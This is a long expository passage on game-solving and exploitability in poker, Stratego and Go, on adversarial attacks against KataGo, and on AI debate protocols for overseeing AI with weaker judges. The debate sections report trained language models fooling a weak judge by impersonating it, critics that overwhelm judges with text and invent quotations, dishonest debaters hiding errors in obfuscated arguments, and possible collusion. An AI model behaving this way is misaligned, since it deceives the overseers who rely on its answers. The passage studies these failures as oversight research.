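In round 1, all totals start at zero, so both players choose between their two actions with equal probability at every decision. If she bets, player 2 calls half the time, and she expects (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5. If she passes, he passes half the time and she loses 1. Otherwise he bets, and she loses 1.5 on average because she is equally likely to call or fold. Passing is worth −1.25, and her current mixture is worth −0.875. Her totals become +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing.

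In round 2, she always bets with the jack. The same arithmetic has changed play at the other information sets. Both players now fold a jack to a bet and call with a queen or king, and player 2 bets after every pass. Her bluff is therefore always called and loses 2, while passing and then folding would lose 1. Betting gains no regret and passing gains 1, so the totals are 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for passing.

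In **round 3**, she bets the jack with probability 0.375/(0.375 + 0.625) = 3/8. Betting is still worth −2 and passing −1, so her mixture is worth −1.375. The totals for betting and passing move to −0.25 and 1, so she always passes in round 4.

Her opening bets with all three cards develop as follows.

| Round | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
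| **3** | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| **4** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The weights affect player 2's totals. In round 2, player 1 never passes, so player 2's totals after a pass do not change. In round 3, player 1 passes a quarter of the time with a queen or a king. If player 2 then bets with a jack, she calls and he loses 2 instead of 1. His regret for not passing grows by that extra 1 times the 1/4 chance that she passes. His totals for betting and passing are now equal at 1/8 each, so in round 4 he bluffs half the time.

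Play can change sharply from round to round, as the table shows, but the average strategy approaches equilibrium. This average weights each round's behaviour at an information set by how often the player's own moves lead there. The value of Kuhn poker to player 1 is −1/18 of a chip. After round 1, a perfect opponent could win 0.36 chips more than the game's value against player 1's average strategy and 0.56 more against player 2's. After round 3, these figures are 0.21 and 0.33.

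### From low regret to an equilibrium

Suppose that after T rounds neither player could have gained more than ε chips per round, on average, by sticking to any one strategy. Write u for player 1's payoff, ū for her average payoff over the rounds, and x̄ and ȳ for the two average strategies, expressed in sequence weights. Because u is linear in each player's weights, the average payoff of a fixed strategy x against all of player 2's past strategies equals its payoff against ȳ. The two regret conditions therefore become

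- u(x, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε for every x, and
- u(x̄, y) ≥ ū − ε for every y.

Setting y = ȳ in the second condition gives ū ≤ u(x̄, ȳ) + ε. Combined with the first condition, this means no x earns more than u(x̄, ȳ) + 2ε against ȳ. Similarly, setting x = x̄ in the first condition shows that player 2 cannot gain more than 2ε by deviating. The averages are therefore a 2ε-equilibrium. The argument needs a zero-sum game because it uses the same ū in both players' conditions.

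Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of its positive counterfactual regrets, and from this they derive the bound

average regret ≤ Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the range of payoffs, |I| the number of the player's information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker this is 4 × 6 × √2/√T, or about 34/√T. A guarantee of 0.01 chips would take more than eleven million rounds, and after three rounds the bound allows a regret of about 20 chips in a game where nobody can lose more than two. It is good enough to prove convergence but much too loose to certify a particular strategy. For that, someone has to measure the exploitability.

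### Abstraction, and Cepheus without it

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. It has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, too many for Zinkevich and colleagues to store. They grouped hands of similar strength into ten buckets at each stage of the deal and made the program play all the hands in a bucket alike, which left 57 million information sets. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the exploitability was 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand, compared with a loss of 750 thousandths for a player who folds every hand.

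But the 2.2 figure applies only inside the simplified game, where the opponent, unlike a real one, also has to treat all hands in a bucket alike. Zinkevich and colleagues pointed this out, but at the time they could not compute exploitability in the full game.

In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that their program Cepheus had solved the game without abstraction. Symmetries between suits reduced the number of information sets to 1.38 × 10¹³. Storing a strategy and a regret for each action would have taken 262 terabytes, but compression cut this to less than 11. The team used CFR+, a variant of the algorithm that resets negative regret totals to zero, so that an action that has done badly can be played again as soon as it becomes useful. A cluster of 200 computers with 24 cores each completed 1,579 rounds in 68.5 days, using about 900 core-years.

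Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind, the unit used in the earlier figures, is the larger compulsory bet). Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with a player who uses the perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour. Because of luck in the cards, that player would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of being behind at the end. The same calculation shows that the dealer's advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind.

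This number comes from separately computing the best response to the finished strategy over the whole game, not from the regret theorem. The theorem concerns average strategies, but Cepheus uses the strategy from the final stage of the computation because the average was more exploitable. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, prove a further regret bound that they offer as a hint towards explaining why CFR+ works so well. The number applies only to the game as modelled, so it would not limit an opponent who could see Cepheus's cards or predict its random numbers.

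Once the best-response computation was available, researchers could also check the older programs that had won computer poker competitions. Bowling and colleagues report each program's exploitability and its average loss to Cepheus over about two million hands, both in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to a perfect opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| **Hyperborean 2007** | 298 | 27 |
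| **Hyperborean 2009** | 441 | 19 |
| **Hyperborean 2010** | 135 | 11 |
| **Hyperborean 2011** | 106 | 8 |
| **CFR-BR (2012)** | 37 | 9 |

Hyperborean 2007 lost little to Cepheus, an almost perfect player, yet a worst-case opponent could win more than a third as much from it as from a player who folds every hand. The 2009 version did better against Cepheus than its predecessors but was much more exploitable. Its designers had solved a finer abstraction in separate fragments, a technique that improves ordinary play but has no guarantee against a worst-case opponent. Cepheus plays the same strategy against everyone and doesn't look for weaknesses, so a program's loss to Cepheus is a poor measure of how much an opponent who knew its weaknesses could win.

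A match result is the payoff against one opponent, while exploitability is the largest loss against any possible opponent. Testing against more opponents can reveal larger losses, but it cannot rule out one that is larger still. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that always plays rock wins every game against an opponent who always plays scissors, but it is maximally exploitable because it loses every game to one who always plays paper. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents reward such brittle play, and therefore measures its agents against exact best responses.

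### Stratego and search during play

Many strong poker programs after Cepheus, playing games where players choose their bet sizes, search during play and recompute their strategy for the current situation instead of trying to store a complete one. The usual method works from what both players can see and tracks every hand either might hold. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, note that this is practical in Texas hold'em, where a player has 1,326 possible hands, but not in Stratego, where each side arranges 40 pieces in secret and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

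Search also makes exploitability harder to measure. The program's strategy no longer exists as a table, so computing an exact best response would require running the search at every information set that the opponent's play could lead to. In Stratego, this computation would be infeasible even without search, because the game has about 10⁵³⁵ states, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

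DeepMind's DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used no search and aimed to learn an approximate Nash equilibrium through self-play. It won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon, where it ranked third. Sokota and colleagues are not very impressed by this, because most strong players had left the site by then and the opponents did not know they were facing a bot with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

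Their own program, Ataraxos, also learns by self-play. Its training rule rewards moves that lead to wins but penalises the strategy for differing too much from its previous version or from random play. These penalties damp the endless cycling that self-play tends to produce in games with hidden information. As training proceeds, the penalty for differing from random play and the size of the updates both shrink. During a game, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces, plays out each candidate move from them, and makes one more small training update before it moves. Training cost less than $8,000, against roughly $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

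Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match was a tougher test than DeepNash's because Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for flaws, and earned $100 for each win. Attendees at the 2025 world championship then won 2 of 40 games against it.

These results still come from games against people. The search can be fragile because it assumes the opponent plays much as Ataraxos would, both when it guesses the hidden pieces and when it plays out moves. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the searched strategy close to the trained one, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it achieved without any search, because the search had adapted to quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

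Smaller games provide better evidence about this style of training. For *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with between 6 million and 27 million information sets, such as noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's marks. Over 7,000 training runs, general-purpose learning methods with suitable penalties did at least as well as methods derived from counterfactual regret minimisation and other equilibrium algorithms. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games resemble one another and that longer training might change the ranking. Still, the result suggests that a method can reach low exploitability in practice without a convergence proof, though nobody can currently check whether this holds for Stratego.

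For large games, researchers generally report what they can measure. *NashPG* (2025) computes exact exploitability in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, but in larger games it tests its method against a specially trained opponent and in 1,024 games against each rival method. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid call their program for an online war game superhuman because it led all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

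### Go programs that lose to weak players

Go has no hidden information, and its best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. If strength in ordinary play led to low exploitability, these programs should be hard to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network, trained on games against itself, with a search that examines a set number of positions, called visits, before each move.

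Their attacker was a program similar to KataGo but trained differently. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but could not see its weights. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones, then to versions with more search, whenever the attacker's win rate was high enough.

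The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then prohibited such passes and trained a second attacker with about 14% as much compute as KataGo. This attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

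The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. An equilibrium player that took each colour equally often would win at least half its games, on average, against anybody, so KataGo is very far from equilibrium. Other networks share the flaw. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and other players have used it against several other leading programs.

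KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. Each defended program then faced newly trained attackers.

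| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ring positions in training (December 2023)** | Gives KataGo a reason to sacrifice two stones | 512 | 91% |
| **Ring positions in training (December 2023)** | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| **Ring positions in training (May 2024)** | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | Ring, trained within the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
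| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| **Vision transformer** | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. But training that attack took less than 5% of the computing used to train its target. People find the variants of the ring attack about equally easy to defend against, while KataGo had to learn each one almost from scratch. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. They suggest that equilibrium-seeking methods like DeepNash's, or training against a varied population of opponents, might do better, but they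 did not test either.

They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. A faster way to generate varied attacks might therefore help defenders, though an attacker who moves last still has an advantage as long as the defence doesn't generalise to new attacks.

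### What a failed attack shows

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning is an approximate best response to its target. If it wins, its winnings are a lower bound on the target's exploitability, because the true best response wins at least as much. If it fails, the target may be sound, or the attacker may have missed a flaw.

A failed attack can make a program look less exploitable than it is, as happened with the May 2023 version of KataGo. The original ring attacker won none of 50 games against it at only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's network had not changed, so its exploitability at any given setting was the same as before, and only the estimate of it had changed.

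Estimates also depend on the method. Timbers and colleagues trained a similar kind of attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, an earlier Go program, and won 90% of games without search but 65% at 800 visits. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that such attacks need a lot of computation for training and search against each target, and proposes a less demanding method that searches for game situations where an agent plays badly. This may find more flaws with the same amount of computation, but it still gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

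An upper bound on worst-case loss has to account for every opponent. An exact best response, a proven limit on regret or a solution to the dual linear program would do so, but none of these is available for full-sized Go or Stratego. The strongest evidence of Ataraxos's soundness is therefore a motivated champion's failure to find a weakness in 20 games. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before their attack. A trained attacker with access to Ataraxos's network would be a much more informative test, though passing it would still not guarantee soundness.

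### Three or more players

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned a basic strategy in self-play through a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, then refined it by search during games. But with more than two players, neither low regret nor an exact equilibrium protects a player as it does in two-player zero-sum games.

A three-player game shows why. Each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays one chip to each of the others. The payoffs always add up to zero, and "all heads" and "all tails" are both Nash equilibria with a payoff of 0 for everyone. But if player 1 plays heads while the others play tails, she loses two chips, although all three have followed an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, combining strategies from different equilibria always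 gives another equilibrium. In this three-player game, the most a player can guarantee herself is an expected payoff of −1, by tossing a coin. The others can keep her payoff that low only by coordinating, for example by secretly tossing one coin and both choosing the side it shows.

The link between regret and equilibrium also fails. Suppose three learners all choose heads in two-thirds of the rounds and all choose tails in the rest. Each earns 0, while always choosing heads would have earned −2/3 and always choosing tails −4/3, so nobody has any regret. Their average strategies, in which each player independently chooses heads with probability 2/3, are not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to always choosing heads would gain 2/9 of a chip per round. The two-player proof used the fact that a strategy's average payoff over the rounds equals its payoff against the opponent's average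 strategy. This equality fails when a player faces two opponents whose choices are correlated.

The learners' joint record of play is still a coarse correlated equilibrium, but a player that uses only its own average strategy against new opponents loses the correlation. Pluribus's winnings are therefore good evidence of how it would do against opponents who play like the professionals it faced, but they do not bound its losses against others. Even playing an exact equilibrium of six-player poker would not bound those losses.

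## Debates between AI systems before a weaker judge

AI debate is a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question that a less capable judge could not answer alone, such as whether a large program contains a dangerous bug. The judge then decides who won, unlike in Go, where the rules determine the winner. The debate is a zero-sum game tree in which each statement is a move. If honest answers receive the highest payoff in equilibrium, developers can train AI systems on the judge's decisions even when nobody can check the answers directly.

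That equilibrium depends on what the players can compute. Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The judge may need to read very little. Suppose Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit with a billion gates, and Bob points to one gate that he says is wrong. The judge has to read only 33 bits, 30 to find the gate and three to check it, by a formula in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026).

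Alice still has to write down a billion values. Recursive debate avoids this. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one that he says is false, Alice splits that one, and so on until the judge can check what is left. If the original claim is false, at least one subclaim at every level is false too, and Bob always picks a false one if he has unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

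A Bob with limited computing power may not manage this. Beth Barnes and her colleagues tested debate with human debaters and judges. In a 2020 post (read aloud in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*), they reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments".

For example, suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, and no known polynomial-time algorithm finds them on an ordinary computer. If each range is equally likely to contain the smaller factor, Bob picks the false subclaim one time in ten. After six levels of splitting, he catches Alice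 in about one in a million debates, although both know she is lying. Honesty is the equilibrium for players with unbounded computation, but Alice does better by lying when both players' computation is limited in this way.

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem by giving up recursion. In their doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. Bob can then go through each one, so an honest debater can win without extraordinary computing power. The judge has to answer only one question, but the debaters' work grows with the full tree of subclaims. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, a tree with six levels of splitting has a million leaves. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument a human can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

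### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits claims and chooses where to continue, while Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The designers fix the number of levels d and a stability parameter ρ, and set r = 1/ρ. The debate then runs as follows.

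1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states a probability for "yes". The protocol draws an answer with that probability and pays Alice r^(d+1) if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too low (a = 1), too high (a = −1) or about right (a = 0). She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true. The protocol draws one combination from it and works out whether the current claim would then be true (m = 1) or false (m = 0). With k levels left, Alice gets r^k · a · (m − p).
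4. Alice chooses a subclaim to continue with, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.
5. At the bottom the judge rules on the remaining claim, and Alice gets a · (m − p), where m is now the judge's verdict.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. Step 3 penalizes him if his estimates for the subclaims do not fit his estimate for the claim above them, and step 5 penalizes him if he disagrees with the judge. In both cases, Alice gains only if she correctly named the direction of his error.

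### One decomposition with numbers

Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and everyone agrees that it does if most of three trials are positive. All three are, and Alice honestly answers "yes". There is one level of splitting, with ρ = 1.5 and therefore r = 2/3. The table gives Alice's expected payoffs against three possible versions of Bob.

| Bob's estimates | First answer | Consistency | Judge | Total |
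|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 for the claim, 1 for each trial** | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| **0.4 for the claim, 1 for each trial** | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| **0.4 for the claim, 0.6 for each trial** | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The third Bob lies consistently. He gives probability 0.4 to all three trials being right and 0.2 to each pair of trials being wrong, so the drug works with probability 0.4, as he said at the start. But two of the three trials must be wrong to change the majority result, so his estimate for each trial has to be off by 0.4, and the judge can expose this by judging any one of them. Bob does worse with either lie than he would by being honest.

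This works because the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρε. A unanimous majority of three has ρ = 1.5. A three-step proof in which every step must hold has ρ = 3, because Bob can doubt one step at a time. He can then report 0.4 for the theorem and 0.8 for each step, for a penalty of only 0.2 at the end. With r still at 2/3, Alice's total is 0.38 instead of 0.44, so Bob does better by lying. Setting ρ to 3 would restore his incentive to be honest but would cut honest Alice's payoff to 1/9. A proof with a thousand steps would need ρ = 1,000.

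Suppose Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. Bob gives "prime" a probability of 0 and says that exactly one of her ten claims is false, each with probability 1/10. His estimates are consistent. Whichever range Alice chooses, her claim about it is true nine times in ten, which matches the 0.9 Bob gave it, so she gains nothing on average in either direction. If she splits the range into ten again, he gives the claim about each part a probability of 0.99. Her expected gain from the whole debate is zero, even though Bob never finds the factor.

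An honest Alice could make the same argument about a number that really is prime, and it would be just as fragile. The protocol has no way to distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both unless ρ is large. Brown-Cohen and Irving's team therefore say they need stability for usefulness but not for safety. Safety here means that a dishonest Alice's average payoff stays below a known threshold when Bob plays well, so the developers can see that training has failed. It doesn't guarantee that she will answer correctly when she has no stable argument.

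### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem has two parts. For completeness, suppose Alice has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it. She then has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in expectation against every Bob, however much computing power he has. For soundness, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does can hold her average payoff to

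Pr[Alice answers correctly]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a smaller η requires a larger Bob. In the drug example, an Alice who is right 70% of the time could expect at most 0.31 + η, compared with 0.44 for one who is always right. Soundness does not require stability, but it holds only on average over the questions.

A second theorem turns this into a claim about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his reply. The order can matter here, unlike in a payoff table with mixed strategies, because each player chooses a single program from a limited class. The proof constructs Bob only after fixing Alice. Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if each player is within ε/ρ^(d+1) of its best possible payoff and at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions lack a stable argument whose subclaims Alice can answer.

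The proof constructs Bob by starting with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. It then searches for a test that Alice has enough compute to run and that distinguishes Bob's estimates from the truth on average. If one exists, the procedure adjusts his estimates so that the test no longer works, then searches for another. This method is online gradient descent, which is related to the regret minimisation used for poker, and its regret bound limits the number of adjustments. Bob's final program runs Alice's program many times, and its size grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims per split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

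But, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can run this construction, because every shift requires the true answers. They have proved that a suitable Bob exists and is not too large, but training still has to find him.

The theorem guarantees nothing about an approximate equilibrium whose error exceeds the permitted limit, and this limit may also be very small. With ε = 0.01, which guarantees more than 95% correct answers, each player in the drug example must be within 0.0044 of its best payoff. With ten levels of the same kind, the limit is about 0.0001. It is smaller still for a claim that rests on a large literature in which two-thirds of the studies support it, so that overturning the majority means discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies. Here ρ = 4, and with ten levels the limit is about 2.4 billionths, although the judge's verdict alone can change the payoff by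 as much as 1.

### A protocol without the estimator

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors on the July 2026 revision. They noticed that the corrected condition matches a known quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which a linear program can compute. With Brown-Cohen, they then designed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026).

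In this protocol, Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob solves the linear program to check how sensitive her argument is. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob uses the solution to set the probability of picking each subclaim. In the drug example, he picks each trial with probability 1/3. If Alice's main claim is false, she must have misreported at least two trials, so he picks a false one with probability at least 2/3, which is 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, or about one in 58 for ten levels of this kind. Repeating the debate raises this probability as high as desired.

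Bob no longer needs a program that would take an impossible computation to construct. His prescribed strategy works against every Alice and on every question. Honesty is also a winning strategy for Alice against every Bob, provided she has a stable argument. Neither player has to compute a response to the other's strategy, so there is much less reason to worry about whether training will find the equilibrium.

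The limit on fragile arguments remains. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can only ask the human judge questions, without access to how the judge reasons, needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^d. If Alice relies on 50 supporting papers out of 99, ρ is 50, because a single bad paper would change the result. A better payoff rule can't remove this requirement.

### How often stable arguments exist

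Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an overview of the protocol, praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original challenge was to tell long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and the protocol rejects both. She thinks it is easy to find things an AI would know without having a compact and stable argument for them, such as how to translate a language it learned without parallel texts, though such cases may be rare.

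Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that independent pieces of evidence could provide stability, but they leave open how often people can find such evidence and recognise that it is independent. Nobody seems to have measured this. The method is more promising for empirical science than for mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. However, a computer can check formal proofs without a debate.

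In the same discussion, Irving agreed that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, because a stronger Alice could hide flaws from him. This condition would hold if both were copies of one model. Irving also agreed that systematic errors by human judges could make the result unsafe even if the debaters play perfectly.

Debate also assumes that one debater will argue for the truth, which may not hold if the two collude. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, avoid this assumption for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. They question a single AI, restore it to a saved state, and question it again, so that it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In one test, their checker needed about 76 judgements for a computation that uses up to 67 million. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes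 somewhere the checker doesn't reset.

### Does training find the equilibrium?

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models with one, three and eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. Training did not produce the predicted behaviour. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based learning. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, since the models were small, the debates were shallow and the verdicts at the bottom of the debates were noisy. They also trained the estimator for accuracy instead of on the protocol's zero-sum payoff, and did not test obfuscated arguments.

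Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with a simpler game at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting text that impersonated the judge, and accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

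To check whether the players' strategies had stopped changing much, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of the solver and critic against versions from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of training, neither player was clearly improving and there was no obvious cycling. This is weaker evidence of equilibrium than the kind of best-response test used for poker and Go.

The critic did not become honest either. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them because it was rewarded for rejections. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations. The solver's answers still improved, so debate training can be useful when one debater is dishonest, but the game the models learn to play includes the judge's weaknesses.

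Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no such gain. Weaker language models gained little from debate in most settings and sometimes did worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found, in Kenton and colleagues' summary, that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Barnes wants experiments to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin, and an accuracy of 57.6% is far from very reliable.

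## Two agents with different goals: finding a Nash equilibrium

Two AI agents that negotiate for different firms can both lose if the talks fail, so their game is not zero-sum. Linear programming and low-regret learning find Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, but not of general-sum games.

Suppose a supplier's agent can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a high price (Firm), propose a moderate, negotiable price (Flexible), or set a low fixed price (Low). A buyer's agent simultaneously decides whether to sign or haggle. Haggling over a firm offer ends the talks, and haggling over a low fixed price only wastes the buyer's time. The supplier's payoff comes first in each cell.

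| | Buyer signs | Buyer haggles |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Flexible** | 5, 3 | 3, 5 |
| **Low** | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |

### Trying every support

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. If we knew the supports of an equilibrium, we could find the probabilities by solving linear equations, because each agent's mixture must give the other agent the same expected payoff from every action in the other agent's support. Support enumeration solves these equations for every possible pair of supports and checks whether each solution is an equilibrium. In a generic table, the two supports have the same size in every equilibrium, because a mixture of k actions never has more than k pure best replies. We therefore need to try only nine pairs here.

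Six of them consist of one action each, and only Firm with signing is stable. For a mixture of Firm and Flexible, let h be the probability of Firm and q the probability of haggling:

- The buyer is indifferent if 2h + 3(1 − h) = 5(1 − h), so h = 1/2.
- The supplier is indifferent if 6(1 − q) = 5(1 − q) + 3q, so q = 1/4.

The supplier then expects 4.5 and would get only 4 from Low, so this is an equilibrium. A mixture of Flexible and Low gives another. A mixture of Firm and Low gives none, because Firm would need a probability of −1.

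| Equilibrium | Supplier | Buyer | Expected payoffs | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard bargain** | Always Firm | Always signs | 6, 2 | 0 |
| **Brinkmanship** | Firm 1/2, Flexible 1/2 | Haggles 1/4 of the time | 4.5, 2.5 | 1/8 |
| **Compromise** | Flexible 1/3, Low 2/3 | Haggles 1/2 of the time | 4, 3.67 | 0 |

Each pair of supports takes little time to check, but in a large table the number of pairs almost quadruples whenever each agent gains an action.

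### Following a path

Lemke and Howson's algorithm, published in 1964, follows a path to an equilibrium instead. An action passes if its owner does not use it or if it is a best reply to the other agent's strategy. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if every action passes. The path starts from an artificial position in which neither agent uses any action, so all five pass. The algorithm then allows one chosen action to fail and keeps the other four passing throughout.

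With Flexible exempt, the walk goes as follows.

1. The supplier puts all its probability on Flexible. Haggling is the best reply, so it now passes for both reasons, and the buyer is free to use it.
2. The buyer haggles. Low is the supplier's best reply, so it too passes for both reasons, and the supplier can start using it.
3. The supplier shifts probability from Flexible to Low until signing becomes as good for the buyer as haggling. This happens when Flexible has probability 1/3.
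4. The buyer shifts from haggling to signing until Flexible becomes as good for the supplier as Low. This happens when the buyer haggles half the time. Flexible now passes as well, and the walk has reached the compromise equilibrium.

At each intermediate stop, exactly one action passes for both reasons. One reason is new, so the algorithm drops the other, which determines the next move. The move back is also determined, so the path can't branch or return to an earlier stop. The path must end because there are finitely many stops, and it can end only where every action passes. The same argument shows that a generic game has an odd number of equilibria, because for any exempted action the paths join the end points in pairs. The number of end points is therefore even, and all of them are equilibria except the artificial start.

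From the artificial start, the algorithm reaches the compromise if the exempted action is Flexible or haggling, and the hard bargain if it is Firm, Low or signing. It never reaches brinkmanship, so an analyst who tried all five exemptions would still miss the only equilibrium in which the talks can collapse.

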